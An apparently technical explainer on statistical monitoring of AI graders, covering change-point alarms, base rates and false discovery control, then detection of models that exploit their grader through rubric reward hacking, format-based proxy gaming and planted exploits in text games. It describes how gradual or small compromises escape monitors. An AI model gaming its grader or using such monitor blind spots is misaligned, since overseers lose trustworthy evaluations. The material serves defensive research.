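CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts assume a sudden jump, but a graded system may learn to exploit its grader over weeks. Wang and Xie explain that CUSUM works well only if *ℓ* is negative on average before the change and positive on average afterwards. During a gradual change, this average can stay negative long after the exploitation has begun.

Suppose *q* rises from 5% to 15% by 0.1 percentage points a day. In a CUSUM tuned to 15%, the average step is negative until *q* passes 9.2%, on day 42, but chance runs of errors can trigger an alarm earlier. With a threshold of 10.5, the alarm typically comes around day 40. By then the grader has accepted about 8,000 extra wrong answers, compared with 1,500 when *q* jumps suddenly. Averaging in a detector tuned to 7% makes the alarm come earlier, because that detector's average step turns positive when *q* reaches 5.9%, on day 9 or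 10.

On a chart, a gradual change often appears as a series of peaks that stay below the threshold. The estimated change point will also be too late, since it marks when the errors became frequent enough to raise the sum. Operators who use it to decide which verdicts to recheck should also include earlier ones.

Updating the baseline can hide a gradual change. If the operators re-estimate the healthy rate every month from the latest audits, a rise of 0.1 points a day adds three points to the baseline each month, and the monitor treats the new rate as normal. They can avoid this by using a fixed baseline from a period they have checked carefully.

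### Errors that come in clusters

Audit results can be correlated even when the audits are selected at random. A popular question that the grader gets wrong can produce many errors on the same day, and a change in users' requests can make a whole day harder than usual.

Suppose a healthy grader is wrong on 4% of accepted answers on most days, but on 14% on bad days, which occur at random one day in ten. The overall error rate is still 5%. But a bad day adds about 5.8 to the CUSUM on average, so an unusually bad one, or two close together, can push it past a threshold of 10.5 and trigger a false alarm. This happens roughly every six weeks, compared with about every 30 years when audits are independent. The e-detector guarantee doesn't apply either, because on bad days the chance of an error exceeds the 5% ceiling.

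Operators can look for this problem in the daily error counts from a healthy period. At a 5% error rate, the standard deviation of the count would be 2.2 errors if the audits were independent. In this example it is 3.7, and the difference would be clear after a few months of data.

If the healthy rate varies only a little, operators can raise the ceiling, as they can with Wald's test. With a ceiling of 7%, detecting a rise to 15% takes about 280 audits instead of 150. A ceiling high enough to cover days when the healthy rate is 14% would make a rise to 15% almost impossible to detect.

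When error counts swing more widely from day to day, operators can treat each day's count as a single observation and learn from past days how much it varies while the grader is working properly. If the bad days come from one difficult topic, they can monitor that topic separately. If they know how results depend on one another, they can build that dependence into the likelihood ratio. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe rules of this kind that are optimal in the limit of rare false alarms, and Saha and Ramdas give an e-detector for sequences in which each result depends on the one before.

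## Setting the alarm when the rate of compromise is unknown

Operators can limit false alarms and detection delay without knowing how often graders become compromised. They calculate the average run length for a grader that stays uncompromised and the worst-case delay for one that is already compromised, so neither depends on the rate of compromise. A design with one false alarm a year and a delay of about 150 audits keeps those figures whether compromise occurs every month or once a century.

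When an alarm goes off, operators want to know how likely it is that the grader is compromised. That depends on the ratio of genuine to false alarms, and therefore on the base rate of compromise.

### Why most alarms can be false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Two records in 100,000 are therefore evidence of a break-in. If a detector catches all of these and raises a false alarm on one innocent record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are genuine. If it catches only 70% of them, with the same false-alarm rate, the share falls to 58%. If it catches all of them but raises a false alarm on one innocent record in 1,000, the share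 falls to about 2%.

The false-alarm rate therefore matters much more than the detection rate when break-ins are rare. In the test results Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to 1,000 times too high for his hypothetical site. He had no data on how often break-ins happen and called his own probabilities subjective, so he was in the same position as most grader operators.

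Suppose the operators investigate every alarm, repair the grader if necessary and restart the monitor from zero. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, call this the simplest way to monitor repeatedly. If a false alarm comes every *F* days on average and a compromise every *C* days, the next alarm is genuine with probability *F*/(*F* + *C*). The table applies this formula to one false alarm a year, then shows what would make 90% of alarms genuine when *q* rises from 5% to 15%.

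| Compromise strikes once in | Genuine alarms, with one false alarm a year | Time between false alarms needed for 90% genuine | Delay at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 78% | 2.5 years | 162 audits |
| 1,000 days | 27% | 25 years | 195 audits |
| 10,000 days | 3.5% | 246 years | 228 audits |

Even in the rarest case, the remedy raises the delay only from about 150 audits to 228, an increase of less than a day, and the grader accepts about 780 more wrong answers before the alarm. The delay grows so little because it depends on the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds ln 10 to the threshold, and at 0.0703 nats of information per audit, that adds 33 audits to the delay. These delays use the cautious threshold of ln *A*. Operators who tune the threshold by simulation start from a shorter delay, but each tenfold step still adds about 33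 audits.

The remedy adds much more delay when the failure is small. When *q* rises only from 5% to 6%, each audit gives 0.00099 nats of evidence, so a tenfold step takes about 2,300 audits, or 23 days. Making 90% of alarms genuine in the rarest case would lengthen the delay from 106 days to 161.

A design with 246 years between false alarms also depends heavily on an accurate model of a healthy grader. In the earlier example with occasional bad days, a threshold that should have produced a false alarm every 30 years produced one about every six weeks. If compromise occurs once in 10,000 days, only 0.4% of that monitor's alarms are genuine. Operators should check how much a healthy grader's error counts vary from day to day before they put much effort into estimating the base rate.

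### Shiryaev's rule

In the early 1960s, Albert Shiryaev found how to calculate the probability of compromise after every observation. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du, 2013) explains that he assumed a healthy process has the same small probability *p* of changing before each observation. If compromise happens once in 1,000 days on average and there are 100 audits a day, *p* is 1 in 100,000.

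Let *O*ₙ₋₁ be the odds that the grader is compromised after *n* − 1 audits. Before the next audit, a fraction *p* of the healthy probability moves to the compromised side and a fraction 1 − *p* stays, so the odds become (*O*ₙ₋₁ + *p*)/(1 − *p*). The audit then multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, Λₙ:

*O*ₙ = (*O*ₙ₋₁ + *p*) × Λₙ / (1 − *p*).

Operators who want to be 90% sure that the grader has been compromised raise the alarm when the odds reach 9 to 1. Shiryaev proved that a rule of this kind has the shortest average delay of any rule with the same probability of raising the alarm before the change. The proof requires independent observations, known distributions before and after the change, and the correct *p*.

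Dividing the odds by *p* gives a new statistic, *R*ₙ = *O*ₙ/*p*, which follows

*R*ₙ = (1 + *R*ₙ₋₁) × Λₙ / (1 − *p*).

As *p* approaches zero, the factor 1 − *p* approaches 1 and this recursion becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion. The odds of compromise approach zero whatever the audits show, because *p* = 0 would mean that compromise never happens. Operators therefore set the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold from the average run length, not from a probability.

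For a small but nonzero *p*, the odds of compromise are close to *p* times the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. Operators can therefore compute the statistic without choosing a base rate, then convert it into a probability for as many base rates as they like. The ten audits in the previous section, four of them errors, raised the statistic to 236. If compromise occurs once in 100 days, the probability that the grader is compromised is 2.3%. The probability is 0.24% for once in 1,000 days and 0.024% for once in 10,000.

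The conversion ignores the repeated division by 1 − *p*, which adds about *p* to the log evidence at each audit. Polunchenko and colleagues note that if the process changes at a constant rate, the Shiryaev–Roberts rule is not optimal, even in the limit of rare false alarms, and this small term is the reason. The term seldom matters in practice. At one compromise in 1,000 days, it adds 0.00001 to the 0.0703 nats from each audit. But for a rise to 6% and one compromise in 100 days, it increases the information from each audit by about a tenth.

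### What a wrong rate does

If the assumed rate of compromise is ten times too high, the calculated odds are also about ten times too high. Suppose the true rate is one compromise in 10,000 days and the operators raise the alarm when the calculated probability reaches 90%. The table gives approximate results for a rise to 15%.

| Assumed time between compromises | Alarms that are genuine | Average delay |
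|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12% | 125 audits |
| 1,000 days | 57% | 155 audits |
| 10,000 days (correct) | 93% | 190 audits |
| 100,000 days | 99% | 220 audits |

With the correct rate, the share is 93% rather than 90% because the last audited error usually pushes the odds above 9. The delays are shorter than those in the first table because they are estimates of the actual average, while the first table's come from the cautious formula.

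Assuming too low a rate of compromise delays the alarm by about 33 audits for each factor of ten. But if the assumed rate is too high, the calculated probability is useless, because the monitor will report 90% when the true figure is 8%. Operators who are unsure of the rate should therefore assume a low one when the rise in *q* is large. For a rise to 6%, the same caution delays the alarm by 23 days for each factor of ten, so it's much harder to justify.

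Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that a wrong assumption about how often streams change can cause frequent false reports. They simulated 100 data streams for up to 400 steps and tested Bayesian rules that assumed each stream had a 50% chance of ever changing. All the rules aimed to keep false reports to 5%. One rule, based on posterior probabilities, made a false report in 95% of the runs where no stream changed. When the changes did follow the assumed pattern, the same rule met its 5% target and reported much sooner than its competitors. A second Bayesian rule made a false report in only 2.9% of the runs without changes, despite the same wrong assumption, so the effect of a wrong prior depends on how the rule uses it.

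### Choosing a threshold without a known rate

**Worst-case design.** Operators can use CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts without assuming anything about when compromise happens, by setting the threshold according to how many false alarms they can investigate. Polunchenko and colleagues point out that the worst-case delay under Pollak's criterion equals the average delay under the least favourable prior, the pattern of change points that makes detection slowest. The operators still won't know what share of alarms will be genuine. To guarantee a minimum share, they have to plan for the lowest rate of compromise they consider plausible, which in the example means 246 years between false alarms.

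Operators can also place a prior over several possible rates and update it as the grader runs. If they give equal weight to one compromise in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 days, the average rate is one in 270 days, because the highest rate dominates. After a year without a compromise, the 100-day rate looks implausible, since a grader compromised that often would have had only a 2.6% chance of lasting the year. The average then falls to one in 1,600 days, and the alarm threshold rises accordingly, which adds about 25 audits to the detection delay.

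This approach uses the data sensibly, but early alarms depend heavily on the initial weights. If the true rate is one compromise per 10,000 days, only about a quarter of alarms soon after launch will be genuine, even though the monitor reports at least a 90% probability of compromise each time. A year without a detected compromise is evidence of a low rate only if the audits would have revealed one.

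Operators who know almost nothing about the rate of compromise *p* lose little by using Shiryaev–Roberts, which leaves the rate out. If every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability that a grader is still healthy after *n* audits is 1/(*n* + 1), which falls much more slowly than it would at any fixed rate. Polunchenko and colleagues report that Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal for priors with such heavy tails, in the limit of rare false alarms.

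**A threshold based on costs.** The operators may find it easier to say how much a false alarm costs them than how often graders fail. Suppose a false alarm does as much harm as *f* wrong answers, and each audit of delay lets through *w* extra wrong answers. With an average run length of *A* audits and information *I* per audit, the cost per audit is approximately

*f*/*A* + *p* × *w* × (ln *A*)/*I*.

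The first term is the loss from false alarms and the second is the loss from late ones. The total is lowest when *A* = *f* × *I*/(*p* × *w*).

If a false alarm does as much harm as 500 wrong answers and *q* rises to 15%, then *w* is 10 and the best *A* is about 3.5/*p*. False alarms should therefore be 3.5 times as rare as compromises, which makes 78% of alarms genuine whatever the rate of compromise. The best share of genuine alarms depends on how harmful the two errors are, so there is no particular reason to aim for 90%. If *q* rises only to 6%, the best share is about a third, because waiting for stronger evidence takes so long.

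The best *A* still depends on *p*, but the operators can compare thresholds over the whole plausible range. For each rate of compromise, the table shows how many more wrong answers, or their equivalent, each threshold leads to per year than the best threshold for that rate.

| Time between false alarms | Compromise once in 100 days | Once in 1,000 days | Once in 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 330 | 470 |
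| 2.5 years | 180 | 80 | 180 |
| 10 years | 750 | 0 | 30 |
| 100 years | 1,900 | 75 | 0 |

A threshold that gives one false alarm every 2.5 years is a good middle setting. It never leads to more than about 180 extra wrong answers a year compared with the best threshold, while failures every 100 days would cause about 6,000 a year even with the best threshold. The detection delay is 163 audits.

If compromise occurs once in 10,000 days, only 8% of this monitor's alarms will be genuine. That is acceptable under the cost calculation because the alarms are so rare. Axelsson would probably object, since he expected staff to lose faith in a detector once about half of its alarms were false, even if they had time to check them all. He based this on studies of power station and factory operators, because nobody had tested it for intrusion detection. The calculation holds only if operators keep investigating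 every alarm properly. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times.

The cost-based threshold is the best of the three approaches for a single grader when the operators can roughly estimate the harm. A worst-case design is simpler and does nearly as well for large failures, because a moderate error in the threshold adds only a few audits.

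### What a pool of graders adds

An organisation that runs many similar graders can learn the base rate of compromise much faster. After a year without a compromise, operators with one grader can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one compromise per grader in about 120 days, while operators with 200 graders can rule out rates above one in about 24,000 days. If seven of the 200 were compromised during the year, the operators could estimate the rate to within a factor of about two and a half. An error of that size changes the delay in detecting a rise to 15% by only 13 audits.

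These figures assume that the graders fail independently and at similar rates. If all 200 use the same vendor's model, one update could compromise them on the same day, and a year without such an update is weak evidence about the next year.

A pool of graders also produces more alarms. If each grader raises one false alarm a year, a pool of 200 raises nearly four a week. The share of alarms that are genuine stays the same, because compromises increase in the same proportion, but the team needs a way to decide which graders to flag.

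### Limiting the share of compromised graders left in use

Exam boards face this problem with reusable questions, any of which may leak. Chen, Lee and Li (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, treat each question as a data stream with its own change point. After each exam, they compare the share of candidates who answered a question correctly with the share expected given the group's ability. They then use a version of Shiryaev's recursion to update the probability that the question has leaked.

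The procedure controls a **compound risk**, which is the expected share of leaked questions among those the board does not flag, given all the data so far. It flags as few questions as possible while keeping this risk below a limit, such as 1%. To do this, it sorts the questions from least to most suspicious and adds them to the safe group as long as the group's average probability of having leaked stays within the limit. The board then reviews the rest.

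The same steps work for graders. Suppose ten graders have these probabilities of being compromised: 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 6%, 30% and 80%. The average of the first seven is 0.6%. Adding the eighth would raise it to 1.3%, so the operators flag the last three. If the pool also contained 20 more graders at 0.1% each, the average including the grader at 6% would be 0.4%, and the operators would flag only the graders at 30% and 80%. The decision about one grader therefore depends on the others. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the pool as a whole, but it gives little protection to a customer who relies on the grader at 6%.

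Chen and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, no other rule that meets the limit can flag fewer questions at that step or produce fewer expected false flags. The model requires the leak rate of each question and the distribution of results before and after a leak, and it assumes that questions are independent.

They also give a version for boards that know only an upper limit on the leak rate and a range for the effect of a leak. Assuming a higher rate raises the calculated probability that a question has leaked, so this version uses the highest permitted rate and the effect in the range that makes a leak look most likely. The compound risk then stays within its limit for any true values in those bounds. A high rate is the cautious assumption for this kind of guarantee, but operators who want most of their alarms to be genuine have to assume a low one.

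Chen and colleagues tested both versions on simulated pools of 500 questions, 50 of which appeared in each exam. They limited the compound risk to 1%. In the more realistic simulation, between 1,001 and 3,000 candidates took each exam, and a leak reached 5% to 10% of them.

| | Leak rates and effects known | Only ranges known |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked share among unflagged questions (median) | Up to 1.3% | Below 0.4% |
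| False flags as a share of all flags (median) | 0% | Up to 73% |
| Questions flagged per exam (median) | Below 3 | Below 7 |

When the board knew only the ranges, it removed more leaked questions than it needed to, and most of its flags could be false. It still had fewer than seven questions to review after a typical exam, which is manageable. In a simulation with weaker signals, about 80% of flags were false even when the board knew every rate. The procedure limits how many leaked questions remain but doesn't limit false flags, so a team that suspends every flagged grader without checking could lose many healthy ones.

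All these results come from simulations. A weak correlation of 0.1 between questions made little difference, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that questions may leak in batches, which their model does not allow for. A vendor update shared by several graders would cause the same problem.

### Limiting false discoveries across many graders

The opposite approach limits the expected share of flags that are false, called the false discovery rate. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) gives a method that does this without assuming anything about how often changes happen. The method also lets operators add and remove streams during monitoring, and it allows results to depend on one another over time and across streams.

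The method divides each grader's Shiryaev–Roberts statistic by the number of audits so far, *t*. The result, *E*, has an expected value of at most 1 while the grader is healthy. If the pool has at most *K* graders and the false discovery limit is *α*, the operators find the largest *r* for which the *r* highest values of *E* are all at least *K*/(*αr*), and flag those *r* graders.

The limit follows from a calculation. When *r* graders are flagged, each healthy one among them adds 1/*r* to the false share. Its *E* is at least *K*/(*αr*), so 1/*r* is at most *αE*/*K*. There are at most *K* healthy graders, and each has an expected *E* of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most *α*.

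With 200 graders, a limit of 10% and a year of audits for each grader, a grader that fails alone needs a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic of 73 million to be flagged. After a rise to 15%, reaching that value takes about 258 audits by the cautious formula. If ten graders fail together, each needs 7.3 million, which takes about 225 audits. The guarantee still requires a correct model of healthy and compromised results, and it requires that operators not use future data to decide which graders to keep.

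The share of flags that are genuine depends on the base rate, but this method can limit the false discovery rate without it. The false discovery rate at a fixed time differs from the share of all flags that are false because it counts a day without flags as 0% false. If no grader ever fails, every flag is false, but the method still meets a limit of 10% as long as it flags something on no more than 10% of days. A false discovery rate of 10% therefore doesn't mean that 90% of flags are genuine.

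Dandapanthula and Ramdas identify a further problem, which arises because operators usually act when an alarm goes off, so the data determine when they look at the flags. If no grader ever changes and the average run length is finite, an alarm will eventually go off, and every flag at that moment will be false. The worst-case false discovery rate at the first alarm is therefore 100% for any method with a finite average run length, however rare its alarms are.

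They let the permitted error grow with the expected monitoring time, a measure they call **error over patience**. If operators want a false discovery rate of at most 10% whenever they choose to act within a year, they divide the 10% by the 36,500 audits in that year. In the example of the 200 graders, the threshold for *r* flags is then 73 million divided by *r* throughout the year. Lee and colleagues' method uses lower thresholds until the end of the year, when it reaches the same one.

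Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the methods on 100 streams of normally distributed data, with a target of 5% and a limit of 400 steps. In each stream that changed, the average rose by half a standard deviation at step 101.

| Method | Any false flag when nothing changed | Steps to flag 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to flag 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Shiryaev–Roberts monitors | 97% | 61 | 68 |
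| Lee and colleagues | 6% | 77 | 68 |
| Dandapanthula and Ramdas | 3% | 85 | 77 |

The separate monitors allowed for the length of monitoring but not for the number of streams, and they raised a false alarm in almost every run. Correcting for the number of streams added between 0 and 24 steps to the delay. This increase is small, and it shrinks when many streams change together, as they might after a vendor's update. The data followed the assumed model exactly, so results with real graders could be worse.

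### Learning from reviewed alarms

After enough alarms, operators can directly estimate what share are genuine. Suppose the 200 graders each produce one false alarm a year, and each is compromised on average once in 1,000 days. In a year, the pool produces about 200 false alarms and 73 genuine ones. If the operators investigate 50 alarms chosen at random, they can expect to find that about 27% are genuine, with a standard error of six percentage points. If they investigate all of them, they can also estimate the rate of compromise by dividing 73 compromises by 73,000 grader-days, which gives one per 1,000 grader-days.

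Both estimates are biased downwards when investigators fail to find the problem in a compromised grader and record its alarm as false. If they recognise only 80% of compromised graders, they will report that 21% of alarms were genuine instead of 27%. They are most likely to miss small failures. Distinguishing a 6% error rate from a 5% one takes about 4,400 audits, so a follow-up check of a few hundred will usually clear the grader.

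Other compromises never set off an alarm. For example, the monitor will seldom react to a hidden trigger that affects ten answers a day. If the pool has 73 such compromises a year as well as the 73 the monitor detects, the true rate is one in 500 days, but the estimate from alarm records is still one in 1,000. The 27% remains a fair description of the alarms, but it doesn't account for compromises the monitor missed.

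The error can also grow with each new estimate. Operators who underestimate the base rate and use Shiryaev's rule will raise the alarm threshold. The monitor will then detect fewer compromises before someone replaces the grader for other reasons, and the next estimate will be even lower.

Choosing which alarms to review can introduce another bias. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines monitors that watch AI agents for unsafe behaviour. Four combinations of monitor and benchmark produced 510 alarms in total, and the share of false alarms ranged from 39% to 58%. Genuine and false alarms received similar risk scores, so no cut-off on the monitor's score could separate them. If unsafe behaviour is rarer in real use than in the benchmarks, the share of false alarms will be higher.

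To save reviewers' time, Yan and colleagues trained a model to rank the likely false alarms first. When reviewers could check only 5% of alarms, the model found a third more false alarms than the best existing method. But a team that reviewed only the top of such a list would greatly underestimate the share of genuine alarms, because the top is not a random sample. As with audits, for a sound estimate the alarms must be chosen at random or with known probabilities.

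Yan and colleagues also warn that safe cases that passed the monitor are a poor guide to safe cases that it flagged, because the monitor separated them. Similarly, compromised graders that triggered alarms may look quite unlike those that did not. Operators can learn about undetected compromises only by thoroughly checking a random sample of the graders that have raised no alarm. A small sample proves little, because even if all 20 graders in a sample are healthy, up to 14% of the others could still be compromised, at 95% confidence.

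## Detecting a model that exploits an unchanged grader

A grader can pass every test on fixed items while the answers it accepts get steadily worse. Operators can't detect this from the verdicts alone. Random audits can reveal it, but they are slow to detect a small increase in wrongly accepted answers and don't identify the cause. Studying how the graded model gets its answers accepted can provide faster and more specific evidence.

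Moya and colleagues cite a typical case, in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The models often listed the label of each example instead, and the verifier accepted this because it checked only whether those labels were right.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

As before, let *p* be the share of all answers that the grader accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that training produces a period of rising reward and falling correctness if, and only if, at some moment

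*p* × (rate of increase of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of increase of *p*).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because the grader accepts more answers.

Suppose the system that submits 14,500 answers a day trains on the grader's verdicts for a week. The grader then accepts 10,300 answers a day instead of 10,000, and 900 of them are wrong instead of 500. The acceptance rate has risen from 69% to 71%, but the number of correct answers accepted each day has fallen from 9,500 to 9,400. The higher error rate among accepted answers lowered the share of submissions that were both accepted and correct by about 0.69 × 3.7 = 2.6 percentage points, while the extra acceptances raised it by only about 0.95 × 2.1 = 2.0 points.

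Gaming can grow for a while before the number of correct answers falls, so a rise in *q* is the earlier warning. If only 620 of the 10,300 accepted answers had been wrong, *q* would have risen to 6%, but the number of correct answers would also have risen, to 9,680.

Moya and colleagues also work out when *q* grows. They treat training as a smooth climb towards higher reward, without the randomness of real training. For correct answers (C), wrong answers that the grader accepts (W) and rejected answers (R), they calculate the direction in which a change to the model's parameters makes that group more likely fastest. Calling these directions *s*, the share *q* grows exactly when

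(*s*_W − *s*_C) · (*s*_C − *s*_R) + *q* × |*s*_W − *s*_C|² > 0.

The first term, "leakage", is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrong accepted answers over correct ones. It is negative when learning to answer correctly moves the model away from the exploit. The second term, "hack bias", is never negative. It is proportional to *q* because wrong answers influence training in proportion to their share of the accepted answers.

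Once exploitation is common enough, training can therefore increase it further. Suppose leakage is −0.08 and the squared distance in the second term is 1. When *q* is 5%, the sum is −0.03 and training reduces the share of wrong answers. At 10%, the sum is +0.02 and training increases that share, which makes the second term larger still. The sum changes sign at 8%. The directions change as the model learns, so the growth may stop. Operators can't calculate either term without knowing which accepted answers are wrong.

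Small rises in the error rate are worth taking seriously when the system trains on the grader's verdicts. CUSUM may need a month or more to detect an error rate of 6%. If the rate stays at 6%, it does limited harm in that time, but if the cause is gaming, it could be much higher by then.

### What the model gains credit for

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed this process while training a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a grader decided whether the answer met each criterion. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

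The researchers compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference and took no part in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on the same 300 questions and found the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

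| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

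The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake. In about a third of cases, a criterion required two things and the grader accepted an answer that contained only one. Graders also credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted an answer on the right topic that lacked the specific point. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so auditors who learn these patterns early can keep looking for them.

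The study's main weakness is that each setup had only one training run. Another is that the panel consists of language models, which may share the graders' errors. However, panel members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Requiring all three panel members to reject a credit also makes the measured shares conservative.

A rising share of false credits doesn't prove that the model is exploiting the grader more often. If false credits stay at 39 per check while genuine ones fall from 61 to 21, the false share rises from 39% to 65%. This would still justify an alarm, because the model would be learning mostly how to earn false credit. Operators should track the number of false credits as well as their share.

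### Turning new credits into an alarm

Operators can feed the same measurement into CUSUM. They keep a fixed set of questions, have each new version of the graded system answer them, and find the questions where the grader rejected the old answer but accepts the new one. A more trusted auditor then checks those new answers. Unlike in an anchor set, the answers change with each version.

Suppose that, in the week of training described above, the system gained 600 new acceptances, 400 of them wrong, and lost 300 acceptances that were correct. Then *q* rises only from 5% to 8.7%. Even a CUSUM tuned to exactly that rise, with the threshold of 10.5 used earlier, needs about 860 random audits, or more than eight days, to detect it. But two thirds of the newly accepted answers are wrong, an error rate that is much easier to detect.

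The operators first need an upper limit on the share of new acceptances that are wrong when the system isn't gaming the grader. If they use the strong grader's highest figure, 28%, and tune the CUSUM to detect 39%, each wrong new acceptance adds ln(39/28) = 0.331 to the sum and each correct one subtracts 0.166. If two thirds of new acceptances are wrong, the sum reaches 10.5 after about 63 checks. The same CUSUM would take about 370 checks to detect the weak grader's initial rate in medicine, 39%, and about 70 to detect its initial rate in science, 63%.

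Operators should measure the ceiling on their own task with a grader they trust. If they take it from the first check of the suspect run, they could treat 63% as healthy. They also need to allow for correlated errors. One long answer can earn several false credits, so it is safer to count each answer as a single observation than to count every criterion separately.

Checking with a panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no other grader. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and calculated how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to answer as if it had the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. Under the weak grader, the training reward kept rising long after that peak. The proof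 that verdicts can't expose false accepts also applies to signals from the model's own probabilities, so this signal isn't guaranteed to reveal them, but it could be an inexpensive way to decide when to start auditing.

None of these checks can detect a flaw in the rubric itself, because the panel applied the same rubric as the grader. When the panel judged medical answers with the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should contain, and only about 9% was for errors and other things to avoid. Auditors should therefore judge some answers without the grader's rubric.

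### Stress tests that change an answer's format

Another sign of gaming is a score that depends more on an answer's appearance than on its content. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) tests for this by altering answers and scoring them again. Five versions of each answer change the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, but keep the meaning and approximate length. Another five keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information.

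Let *F* be the average drop in score when the format changes, and *C* the average drop when the wording or content changes. The test calculates

*G* = *F* / (*F* + *C*)

and flags the answer as gaming if *G* is above 0.6. If a judge gives the original 8.0, the reformatted versions 7.1 on average and the reworded ones 7.7, then *F* is 0.9, *C* is 0.3 and *G* is 0.75, so the test flags the answer.

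The ratio ignores the size of the drops, so the test also flags an answer that loses only 0.02 points from reformatting and 0.01 from rewording. When rewording raises the score, *G* falls outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues state. One of their examples has an *F* of 0.31 and a *C* of −0.12, which gives a *G* of 1.6. Operators who use the test should set a minimum value for *F* and decide in advance how to treat negative values.

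To measure the method's accuracy, three people labelled 1,200 pairs of answers from models trained against GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B as the judge. About 17% involved gaming. On all 1,200 pairs, the method had a precision (the share of flags that are right) of 71.7% and a recall (the share of gaming that it catches) of 75.2%. The abstract reports higher figures, 74.2% and 78.6%, which match the results for only one task with one judge, summarisation with GPT-4.

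Those results come from combining the stress test, a check on reasoning, and a tracker that compares the judge's scores with human scores. Without the stress test, precision was 68.1% and recall 70.8%, so the test added about four points to each. Precision would be much lower where gaming is rare. If 1% of answers involved gaming and the method's error rates stayed the same, about 11% of its flags would be right.

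The paper also reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on agents trained in games and simulations. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, July 2025) had already reported the same figures, on the same number of labelled episodes, for six detectors that did not include the stress test. The figures are therefore not evidence that the stress test works.

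The results depend on several thresholds, including a cut-off of 0.6 for *G*, which Akter and colleagues chose using human labels. Raising it to 0.8 increases precision to 88.3% but reduces recall to 64.1%. They report a recall of 75.2% at 0.5 and 78.6% at 0.6. Raising the cut-off can't increase recall on the same answers, so these two figures probably come from different sets of data.

Software also checks whether each altered version keeps the original meaning, and the strictness of that check matters just as much.

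| Check on altered versions | Precision | Recall | Legitimate answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 68.2% | 82.1% | 14.8% |
| Standard | 74.2% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Strict | 80.1% | 71.3% | 3.1% |

When Akter and colleagues tested new kinds of alteration with the same cut-off, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. A moving cut-off that flags roughly the top tenth of recent *G* values performed almost as well. But it is a poor choice for monitoring because it flags about a tenth of answers however much gaming there is, so it can hide a gradual increase in gaming.

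Format tests also miss most exploits that still work after reformatting. The stress test alone caught 76% of gaming that relied on format, but only 14% of confident false claims, 12% of flattery and 18% of invented citations. The tracker, which uses human scores, caught 67% to 71% of each of these three, so the stress test can't replace audits for such exploits.

### Exploits planted on purpose

Researchers can plant an exploit and record whether the model uses it, instead of looking for unknown exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) did this with text games such as Wordle. The models could access files in which the researchers had planted a hidden solution, a bug in the game's code, a copy of the opponent's instructions, or a file that could change what the opponent read. Ordinary software detects when a model uses one of these exploits, so nobody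 has to interpret the model's behaviour.

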